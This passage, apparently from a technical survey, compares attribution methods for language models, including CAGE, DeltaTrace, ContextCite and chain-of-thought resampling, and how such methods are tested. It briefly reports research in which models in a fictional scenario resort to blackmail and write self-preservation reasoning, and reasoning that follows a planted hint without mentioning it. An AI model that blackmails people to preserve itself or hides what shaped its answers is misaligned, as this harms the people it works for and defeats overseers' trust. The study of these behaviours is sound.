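| Probability of "negative", keeping the note "disliked" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the whole answer, "disliked" and "negative" | −0.1 | −2.3 | 2.2 |
| Probability of "negative" when the model writes a new note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. "Not" scores zero when the note stays fixed because the model can reach its verdict from the note alone.

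### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a contract that states which question it answers. The contract specifies five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- Score: the number being explained, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- Conditioning: whatever the analyst holds fixed.
- Output: the token or passage being explained.
- Process: how the model generates text, for example from left to right.
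- Eligible features: the tokens that can receive a score.

Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of attribution for autoregressive models. Local next-token attribution scores all the available tokens, including those the model generated, by how much they helped predict the next one. Prompt-conditioned attribution explains the same token but holds the generated prefix fixed and scores only the prompt. Span-level prompt attribution also scores only the prompt, but explains a whole generated passage.

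In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." When all earlier tokens are eligible for attribution, integrated gradients attribute "noir" mostly to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. When only the prompt is eligible, most of the attribution goes to "black", which accounts for the meaning of "noir".

A prefix that is held fixed is still part of the input. With integrated gradients, the prefix tokens keep their real embeddings along the whole path, while the prompt tokens start from the baseline. The prefix tokens therefore score exactly zero, and the prompt scores add up to what the prompt contributes given that prefix.

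Nguyen measured the difference on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, using 120 short questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. With all tokens eligible, the absolute attribution was divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
| --- | --- |
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Chat-template tokens mark where the text and each speaker's turn begin. Much of the attribution they received went to the token that marks the start of the text, which acts as an attention sink.

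When Nguyen held the prefix fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same. An analyst therefore can't get a prompt-conditioned attribution by computing a local one and dropping the prefix scores. The exact figures may not carry over to other settings, because they come from one method and one model, on which that method often fails completeness, and because a long chain of reasoning contains far more generated text than a 16-token answer.

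### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading a local attribution as if it explained the role of the prompt. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and an analyst who scores all the preceding tokens finds that most of the attribution is on the summary's own words. The scores show only that those words helped to predict the next one, not that the document played no part.

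The choice of question also affects what the analyst tries to fix. An analyst using a local attribution may try to change how the model generates text, while one using an attribution restricted to the document may find a misleading sentence in it.

Restricting the scores to the document doesn't solve the whole problem. If a sentence in the document led the model to write a wrong name, and the invented fact followed from that name, the sentence may score close to zero once the name is held fixed, as "not" did when the note was held fixed. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in long reasoning, where existing tools tend to credit the model's intermediate thoughts instead of the original input.

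### CAGE: tracing influence through generated text

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz trace the credit given to generated text back to the prompt. Their method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), builds a graph in which every prompt token and generated token is a node. Arrows run from earlier tokens to the generated tokens they influence. The method has three steps:

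1. Use any attribution method to score all the earlier tokens for each generated token.
2. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide each generated token's incoming scores by their sum so that they add up to 1.
3. Add up the influence along every route from the prompt to the output being explained.

If A is the matrix of normalised scores, with one row for each receiving token and one column for each source, the total influence is

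A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influences, A² the routes through one intermediate token, A³ the routes through two, and so on. The sum is finite because every arrow points forward in the text, so no route can be longer than the text.

We can also understand the result as a random walk. The walk starts at the output token and repeatedly jumps from the current token to one of its sources, with the normalised scores as probabilities, until it reaches the prompt. A prompt token's total influence is the probability that the walk ends at that token, so the totals for one output token add up to 1.

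For example, take two prompt tokens and two generated tokens:

| Receiving token | From prompt token 1 | From prompt token 2 | From the first output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First output | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Second output, direct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second output, total | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26 | 0.8 |

The two prompt tokens have equal direct scores. But the second output token depends mainly on the first output token, which depends mainly on prompt token 1, so prompt token 1 has almost three times as much total influence as prompt token 2.

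To explain several output tokens, CAGE adds up their rows. For both outputs together, the totals are 1.54 and 0.46, which count the first output once for itself and again through the second. This differs from explaining the log-probability of the whole answer, which by the chain rule is the sum of its tokens' conditional log-probabilities. For that sum, adding up the direct effects of removing a prompt token already gives the right total. In the running example, "not" has an effect of 2.2 on the note and 0 on the verdict, for a total of 2.2. CAGE is therefore most useful for explaining only the last part of an answer.

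### Results for CAGE

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the results with each method's direct scores. They worked with sentences instead of single tokens to save time.

One test used mathematics word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. Attribution coverage was the fraction of relevant sentences whose attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons and raised coverage by 40% on average. The gains varied widely. Coverage on Llama 3 8B rose from 0.26 to 0.44 when the base method replaced whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, but coverage on Qwen 3 8B stayed at 0.58 with integrated gradients. This measure assumes that a model should rely about equally on every relevant sentence, which needn't be true.

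CAGE also won all 40 deletion comparisons in each of the paper's two main tables. Deletion scores improved by an average of 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on multi-step questions and a fact-listing task. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, where lower is better.

The fact-listing task also shows how hard it can be to interpret the graph. A model read five facts and listed the second, third and fifth. Walker and Ewetz explained the last two facts it listed. CAGE also assigned credit to the second fact, which they interpret as the model keeping track of what it had already used. But CAGE would also credit that fact if the model had used its first list entry only to copy the format.

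Other work has found that indirect routes matter. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan and colleagues report that tracing attribution back through the reasoning even once makes it more faithful. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces answers back through the turns of a conversation, where one reply may summarise an earlier one. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

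*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same formula as CAGE to models that read images, but gives longer routes less weight. In one example, the part of an image showing an officer's cap ranked 164th out of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by its strongest single route, and second by the sum of all its routes.

### Linear flow and missing minus signs

CAGE assumes that a generated sentence passes on its influences in the proportions it received them. Suppose the model writes "Anna is 30 and lives in Rome", drawing equally on one prompt sentence about her age and another about her city. The model then works out her year of birth, with 80% of the influence coming from the sentence it just wrote. CAGE assigns 40% to the age and 40% to the city, even though the city has no bearing on the calculation. Attributing by token instead of by sentence would separate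 the two facts better, but a single token can also carry several pieces of information. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE's graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

Normalisation also hides how strong an influence is. Raw scores of 2 and 1 become 0.67 and 0.33, and so do raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01. A token that barely depends on anything before it therefore passes on as much credit as one that depends heavily on the prompt.

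Setting negative scores to zero can hide an influence completely. Suppose a prompt sentence leads the model to write down a doubt, and this doubt makes the final answer less likely. The arrow from the doubt to the answer has a negative score, which CAGE sets to zero. If the prompt sentence has no other route to the answer, its total score is zero, even though removing the sentence would make the answer more likely.

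Walker and Ewetz say that negative scores would make the totals unstable, with signs flipping and values growing as they pass through the graph. They tested simpler versions on 100 multi-step questions with Qwen 3 8B. When the base method replaced whole sentences, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 for full CAGE, 0.212 without normalisation and 0.214 when negative scores were also kept. Direct scores alone gave about 0.24. But with a base method that multiplies attention by integrated gradients, dropping normalisation improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, and made no difference on Qwen 3 14B. The paper's claim that relaxing either rule, normalisation or the exclusion of negative scores, consistently harms performance is therefore too strong.

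Negative scores can be kept if the analyst doesn't propagate them through a token graph. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run the model once on the original prompt and once with the tokens being explained replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. The response is the same in both runs. For an operation with input a and output h, the method uses the slope between the two runs,

(h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀),

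instead of the gradient at the original input. It multiplies these slopes backwards through the network, and the resulting scores add up exactly to the change in the response's log-probability. For products, such as attention weights times values, it uses the averages of the two runs.

This partly solves a problem with AttnLRP, whose scores for "not good" depended on whether the network computed b − 2ab or b(1 − 2a). DeltaTrace gives −1 to "not" and 0 to "good" for both forms. It gives nothing to the constant, because the constant doesn't change between the runs. But the grouping still matters with three factors. For 2 × 3 × 4 and a baseline of zeros, DeltaTrace gives the same uneven scores as AttnLRP.

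On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues (lower is better). FlashTrace did better when the model had to look up several items at once, scoring 0.352 to DeltaTrace's 0.429 with eight items. The deletion test may favor DeltaTrace, because both replace tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, DeltaTrace in its second run. DeltaTrace also found more of the annotated evidence than FlashTrace on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks.

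### ContextCite: predicting the effect of missing sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the response fixed but needs no access to the network's internals. It deletes random sets of sentences from the context and records the probability p of the original response after each deletion. It then fits a linear formula that predicts log[p / (1 − p)] from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

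The fitting procedure, LASSO, tends to produce formulas in which most weights are zero. This suits the task because a generated statement often depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs of the model were enough for a good fit, while removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs plus the original run.

A linear formula can't represent an interaction. If we fit one to the order-sensitive model's sentiment scores without LASSO's penalty, which pushes weights toward zero, "not" gets a weight of −1 and "good" gets 0. These match the Shapley values, but the formula is wrong by 0.5 on each of the four texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore check how well the weights predict the effects of further random deletions. On news summaries and two question-answering datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the other methods they tested. Attention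 weights came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

ContextCite looks for sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence should score highly. So should hidden instructions planted in a document to manipulate the model. In tests of such attacks, the planted text had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

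ContextCite explains one statement in a longer response by measuring the statement's probability given the response so far. This is a prompt-conditioned attribution, so it can miss a context sentence that influenced the statement only through an earlier part of the response. If the model in the running example were given a whole page of text and wrote the same note before its verdict, ContextCite would give every sentence on the page a score of zero for the verdict.

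### Editing a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In the forum post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, Gao (2023) tested whether this reasoning affects the answer. Gao took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed one number by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. A model that strictly followed the altered text should have got nearly all the answers wrong, but GPT-4 got 68% right and GPT-3.5 got 33% right. On problems GPT-4 could solve only with written reasoning, it still got 65% right.

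This doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. One reader suggested that it may have treated the changed number as a typo and continued with the correct one. Another pointed out that a model can easily recover a number it only has to copy, so changing the result of a calculation would be a better test.

Gao also calculated Shapley values between the numbers in a chain of thought, because Shapley values divide the credit when a model takes a vote among several copies of a number. To keep the calculation manageable, Gao scored only the numbers and replaced absent ones with underscores. As in CAGE, Gao set negative scores to zero and scaled the rest to add up to 1.

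In one sample text, the scores were more spread out for more capable models. The entropy of the scores, which measures this spread, was 0.80 for an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. A single text is weak evidence for a trend, and the scaling removes any difference in the overall strength of the influences.

A third reader objected that Shapley values let tokens join in any order, while order matters in language. The order in which tokens join doesn't change word order, so the objection is more persuasive if it is about generation order. The model wrote the first number before the second, and averaging over all joining orders ignores this.

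### Resampling and blocking reasoning steps

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared three ways to measure the importance of a sentence in a chain of thought. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences per solution:

- Forced answers: stop the model before and after the sentence, make it answer immediately, and compare the answers.
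- Resampling: let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. Compare the final answers, counting only the continuations from before it that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
- Attention blocking: keep the text fixed, block all later attention to the sentence, and measure how the predictions for later sentences change.

Forcing the model to answer immediately made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more importance to sentences that make a plan or express doubt. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considered 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In the 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and resampled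 continuations from that point were correct much more often. Forcing an immediate answer did not show this increase, because the plan helps only once the model has carried it out.

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect on what the model writes next. Bogdan and colleagues use attention blocking to isolate direct effects between sentences. Blocking excludes the effect of writing different words, but it doesn't isolate direct effects completely, because it also changes the internal vectors of all the sentences in between.

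The two methods agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should matter more. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different effects and resampling is noisy. Blocking also gives the model an unusual input, so the correlation can't show which method is wrong when they disagree.

When a sentence is resampled, the model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer appears. The number of attempts needed is the idea's resilience. They tested this in a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts,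 and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

The study also bears on Gao's experiment with edited numbers. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts barely changed the rate of blackmail, but sentences sampled from the model at the same point reduced it by up to 100%. The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion, where the plan changed after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of sampled ones. An edit may therefore have little effect because the inserted text didn't fit, rather than because the reasoning was unimportant.

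### Rescoring an answer or generating a new one

ContextCite, DeltaTrace and attention blocking all rescore existing text, while Gao's edits and resampling have the model generate new text. Nguyen treats the two approaches as answers to separate questions. Rescoring shows how much the input supported the exact words in the existing text, while regenerating shows what the model would have written instead.

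The results can differ in either direction. If removing a sentence from the prompt makes the model write "hated" instead of "disliked", the log-probability of the original answer may fall sharply while the verdict stays the same. Removing "not" has no effect on the verdict if the old note stays in place, but usually reverses it if the model writes a new note.

Macar and colleagues used misleading hints to show how the text a model has already written influences what it writes next. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For 40 questions, they selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer,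 and the increase was usually gradual. The hint's influence was therefore spread over many sentences and persisted after the hint was removed. If an analyst kept all that reasoning fixed and scored only the final answer, the hint could appear almost irrelevant.

However, regenerating text takes a lot of compute. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence solution produces 14,400 partial solutions. The results are also noisy, which makes small effects hard to detect. If an answer appears about half the time, its measured frequency after 100 continuations has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such frequencies has a standard error of about 7. New continuations also differ in wording and length, so the analyst has to compare final answers or match sentences by meaning, whereas rescoring can assign an effect to every original token.

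An analyst can combine the two approaches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used rescoring to find the most relevant sentences in a long context, then gave the model only those sentences and had it answer again. On two question-answering datasets, the new answers were more accurate than those based on the full context.

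## How can competing attribution methods be tested?

Published comparisons often differ on which attribution method is best. Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real language model, so researchers rank the methods with indirect tests. These tests measure different things, and some favour methods that work the same way as the test.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests run the model on texts with missing tokens, so they share occlusion's problems. Closing the gap left by a missing token moves the later tokens to new positions, while using fillers or zero embeddings gives the model unfamiliar inputs. The texts become more unnatural as the test removes more tokens. Shilpika and colleagues average over every possible word in the gap for single tokens. This would avoid both problems, but it takes too many model runs when many tokens are missing.

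These tests also favour methods that remove tokens. Occlusion ranks a token by the effect of removing it, which is what the first step of a deletion test measures. Huang and Chan therefore expect value zeroing, which zeroes one token's representation at a time, to be the theoretical upper limit when a test tracks the output probability. This argument applies only to the first deletion. If "superb" and "brilliant" are redundant, removing either one changes nothing, so a method that removes one token at a time could rank both last.

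In practice, the ranking varied with the test and the model. Huang and Chan deleted or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted label changed. The table gives averages over three classification datasets. Higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion:

| Method | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
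| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.261 | 0.142 |
| Saliency | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.233 | 0.218 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network. It had the best insertion score on Llama, but only because of one dataset, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. DeepLIFT scored 0.10 there and value zeroing scored 0.19 (lower is better). On long film reviews, value zeroing did better, scoring 0.08 to DeepLIFT's 0.12.

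ReAGent did little better than random scores, but Huang and Chan limited it to 32 steps to save time. Zhao and Shan let ReAGent run until it met its stopping condition, so the 32-step version may have ended too early.

Neither test shows whether a method has detected the effect of word order. For "not good", the order-sensitive and order-blind models return the same outputs throughout both tests, because neither test evaluates "good not".

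### Soft perturbation tests

Soft perturbation tests use the size of the attribution scores as well as their ranking. Zhao and Aletras proposed them for classifiers in 2023, and Zhao and Shan adapted them to text generation. The scores must lie between 0 and 1 because the tests use them as probabilities. The sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test sets the embedding to zero with that probability and otherwise keeps it.

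Let D be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original and the altered text, and D₀ the same distance when every embedding is zero. In Huang and Chan's version, the results are

sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀ and comprehensiveness = D / D₀.

Higher is better for both. Important tokens should preserve the prediction when the test keeps them and change it when the test removes them. D is the Hellinger distance,

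H(p, q) = √[½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²],

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Huang and Chan object that the expected share of tokens kept equals the average score, so methods with higher scores keep more text. Suppose one method gives both words in "not good" a score of 0.5 and another gives both 0.9, so neither distinguishes between the words. If D is the difference in sentiment score, only the complete text has a sufficiency above zero. The expected sufficiency is therefore the probability of keeping both words, which is 0.25 for the first method and 0.81 for the second.

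The bias was large on real text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores also had higher sufficiency than all six methods (0.132 against 0.032 to 0.089). Zhao and Shan's ranking of ReAGent and the largest reported leads for HETA both come from uncorrected versions of these tests.

### Keeping the same share of text

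Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the scores average a target share π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₙ^α) / n = π.

This preserves the tokens' ranking. With π = 0.5, both methods in the example keep each word with probability 0.5, so both have a sufficiency of 0.25. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%, average 15 random alterations at each share, and report the area under the resulting curve.

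The corrected result still depends on the scale of the scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 already average 0.5, so the correction doesn't change them. Dividing both by ten gives 0.09 and 0.01, which the correction turns into about 0.61 and 0.39. The test now keeps the less important word almost four times as often, even though dividing by ten changed neither the ranking nor the ratio of the scores. Researchers therefore have to put all the methods' scores on a common scale before applying the correction.

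Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets, and no method dominated on sufficiency. DeepLIFT led on one model with 0.505, just ahead of input × gradient and integrated gradients at 0.504, while input × gradient and saliency tied for first on the other at 0.467. Random scores came last on every dataset, with averages of 0.427 and 0.365.

For the most part, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods misranked the most important tokens.

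### Grad-ELLM

The same paper introduces Grad-ELLM, an attribution method for decoders. At each layer, attention gives the last position a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token. Grad-ELLM calculates how sensitive the target token's logit is to each coordinate of this sum. If w is the vector of these sensitivities, λᵢ the weight of token i and vᵢ its value vector, the token's score at that layer is

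Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ w · vᵢ).

The method then combines the scores from several layers. It uses the matches between queries and keys, rescaled from 0 to 1, instead of the softmax attention weights, so tokens that receive little attention can still get a noticeable score. The method takes about 0.3 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 6 seconds for integrated gradients and 45 seconds for value zeroing.

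Grad-ELLM scores each position by the information the last position takes directly from it. If an earlier layer has already carried the negation from "not" to "good", the last position can get it from "good", and Grad-ELLM then attributes the negation to "good". Grad-ELLM also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any word that counts against the prediction.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, with 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up on one and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. The larger lead comes entirely from the yes-or-no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.40. On the other four datasets, its average was 0.55, slightly behind attention and value zeroing at 0.57. One dataset can dominate the average because comprehensiveness can exceed 1. For example, removing only "not" from "not good" changes the sentiment score by 2, but removing both words changes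 it by 1.

Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they report. The other methods mostly ran with default settings, so small leads for Grad-ELLM are weak evidence. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Grad-ELLM led attention by only 0.420 to 0.416 on comprehensiveness, while attention had the best sufficiency. Random scores beat DeepLIFT, input × gradient and integrated gradients on comprehensiveness for this model, so the correction doesn't guarantee that this measure separates real methods from chance.

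### Why two studies rank the same methods differently

HETA's alignment test, which Pramanik and colleagues ran on four models, puts ReAGent far above integrated gradients. ReAGent scored between 3.35 and 3.78, and integrated gradients between −0.41 and −0.28. The coverage test for CAGE in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* gives nearly the opposite result. With direct scores, which don't trace influence through generated text, integrated gradients did better on three of four models:

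| Test and method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage (higher is better), integrated gradients | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Coverage, ReAGent | 0.252 | 0.309 | 0.196 | 0.250 |
| Deletion (lower is better), integrated gradients | 0.257 | 0.429 | 0.310 | 0.204 |
| Deletion, ReAGent | 0.283 | 0.277 | 0.248 | 0.202 |

The deletion test used the same mathematics problems, but ReAGent did better on Llama 8B and Qwen 4B, with almost no difference on Qwen 8B. When CAGE traced influence through the generated text, ReAGent did better on the deletion test for all four models.

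The alignment and coverage tests differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | HETA's alignment test | CAGE's coverage test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output explained | First token of the answer to a science question | Last sentence of a worked solution |
| Unit scored | Token | Sentence |
| Irrelevant text | A passage from a story | Inserted copies of "Unrelated sentence." |
| Relevant text | Tokens that GPT-4o and GPT-5 both marked as necessary | Every original sentence of the problem |
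| Pattern that scores well | Most attribution on the evidence | Similar attribution on every relevant sentence |

The last difference alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a text has three relevant sentences. Method A gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the attribution. Method B gives them 20% each and puts the remaining 40% on irrelevant text. If the alignment measure counts whole sentences, A scores 1 and B scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share, here between 17% and 50%, so A scores 1/3 and B scores 1.

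The CAGE experiments also used a different implementation of ReAGent. They had to replace whole sentences, so they generated the replacements with Longformer, a model for long texts, instead of RoBERTa.

A more basic problem with the alignment results is that the values above 1 reported for ReAGent are impossible under the stated definition, because its scores, like HETA's, are never negative. The alignment results also conflict with the same paper's comprehensiveness results, which rank integrated gradients above ReAGent on all three datasets for GPT-J and Phi-3. The two studies therefore don't establish a general ranking of these methods.

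### Completeness and the choice of question

Checking for completeness doesn't show how good a method's ranking is either. On a mixture-of-experts model, Nguyen compared the completeness error of integrated gradients for each generated token with how far its ranking beat random rankings. The correlation was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so larger errors went with slightly worse rankings but accounted for only about 7% and 5% of the variation in ranks.

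Nguyen argues that a test has to match the question the attribution is used to answer. It should change only the tokens that can receive a score, hold everything else fixed, and measure the output quantity that the attribution explains. If an attribution explains a logit but the test measures probability, a poor result may reflect this mismatch rather than a flaw in the attribution. For the same reason, a test of how the prompt affected an existing answer should rescore that answer instead of generating a new one.

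### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test a method more directly when they know the correct scores. For a linear model with weights W, for example, integrated gradients should return W(x − x₀). Checking this, as Nguyen did, can reveal programming errors, but it doesn't show that the method works on a language model.

In artificial tasks, such as Lu and Datta's symbol sequences, the researcher knows the rule that generated the labels and can train a network to follow it. But high accuracy alone doesn't prove that the network learned this rule, because another rule might give the same labels on the training data. Testing the network on sequences where the two rules disagree can show which one it learned.

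Another option is to insert irrelevant text into ordinary language. Zhao and Shan ran tests on word pairs separated by a distracting sentence. They kept only texts where the model made the same prediction with and without that sentence, which left 37 to 149 texts per model. The matching predictions show that the model doesn't need the sentence, but the sentence may still change the probability of the prediction.

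Labels for relevant text have a similar weakness. In one example from the alignment test by Pramanik and colleagues, a passage says that photosynthesis mainly occurs in leaves, and the question asks where it occurs. A model may be able to answer without the passage. A faithful attribution would then credit the question, but it would score poorly on the alignment test for not crediting the passage. To check for this, researchers could remove the passage from each example and keep only the examples that the model then gets wrong.

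Two human experts checked the labels for 200 of these texts. About 93% of the tokens marked by the language models were relevant, and the models marked about 88% of all relevant tokens. This supports using the labels to locate evidence in a text, but it doesn't show which tokens the tested model used.

### Counterfactual tests

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's 2024 test replaces the tokens that an attribution method scores highest instead of removing them. A second model writes fluent replacements intended to reverse the prediction. An attribution method does better if replacing fewer of its top tokens reverses the prediction. The changed texts are usually much closer to ordinary language than texts with deleted or masked tokens.

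When a test uses a model to replace the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, the result also depends on that model. In "The film was good", replacing "was" with "wasn't" reverses the sentiment, although "was" did little to make the review positive. The test could therefore give a high score to a method that ranks "was" first. Having the same model replace randomly chosen tokens would show how often it can reverse a prediction without attribution.

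The test can also fail to distinguish words with different contributions. Changing either word in "not good" can reverse its sentiment, giving "very good" or "not bad", so the test would miss the difference between the Shapley values of −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". Because it replaces words in place, it also doesn't test the effect of their order.

### Training models on incomplete texts

Researchers can also make the test inputs familiar to the model. Hase et al. and Vafa et al. did this by fine-tuning existing models on incomplete texts. The 2026 paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes including incomplete inputs in training from the start. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens, so a mask is a normal input that stands for missing information.

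In masked diffusion training, a program chooses a masking rate t between 0 and 1, then masks each token with probability t. If every rate is equally likely, the probability that exactly k of a token's n − 1 neighbours remain is

[(n − 1)! / (k! (n − 1 − k)!)] ∫₀¹ (1 − t)ᵏ tⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dt = 1/n,

where "neighbours" means all the other tokens in the text. Every number of remaining tokens is therefore equally likely. The Shapley formula gives coalitions of different sizes the same weights, so this kind of training covers the range of incomplete texts that Shapley values require.

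The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the model also has other features meant to make it interpretable.

Attribution scores can be unfaithful even when the inputs resemble the model's training data. A model trained to fill gaps learns to predict missing words from the rest of the text. If it can predict "not" from the surrounding sentence, masking "not" may hardly change the output, even though the word matters. The conditional value function has the same problem, since its scores partly reflect which words tend to occur together.

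The approach is also hard to extend to word order. Masking leaves the remaining tokens in place, so it doesn't make shuffled text familiar to the model. Training on shuffled text would change the behaviour that the test should measure. The model would start to ignore order if it learned to give the original answer for every arrangement, or become more sensitive to order if it learned to reject shuffled text.

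### What a test of order would need

A test of order needs pairs of natural texts with the same words in different orders, such as "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money". The two names should have the same number of tokens so that swapping them doesn't move "owes". Other pairs should serve as controls because their order shouldn't matter, such as "superb and brilliant" and "brilliant and superb". The researcher can measure the effect of order directly as

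Δ = f(original text) − f(rearranged text).

An order score should be close to zero when Δ is zero and generally larger when Δ is larger, but it needn't equal Δ. For "not good", Lu and Datta's absolute order scores add up to only −1/6, although swapping the words changes the output by 2. Comparing rankings across many pairs is therefore better than comparing the sizes of individual scores.

The test also needs models that are known to ignore order. A researcher can make one from any existing model by adding a program that undoes every rearrangement before the model reads the text. For "not good", this turns the order-sensitive model into the order-blind one:

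| Text supplied | Original model | Model with order restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not good | −1 | −1 |
| good not | +1 | −1 |

The two versions also agree on every text with missing words, so Shapley values and occlusion give them identical scores. Gradients and relevance propagation applied to the network also give identical scores, because the program doesn't change the original text. A valid order score must be zero for the version with order restored. Lu and Datta's order features pass this check, but Bakish and colleagues' position relevance could fail it, because it can be above zero even when moving a word has no effect.

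A method that always returns zero would also pass, so the test also needs models known to use order. Lu and Datta's symbol tasks could provide such models, though a decoder would need the sequence placed inside a fixed prompt.

Stability under rewording can't replace such a test. Pramanik and colleagues compared token rankings for active and passive versions of the same sentences and found a correlation of 0.91 for HETA. But a method that gave every word a fixed score from a dictionary would be perfectly stable for the words the two versions share, and it would score each word the same in "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money".
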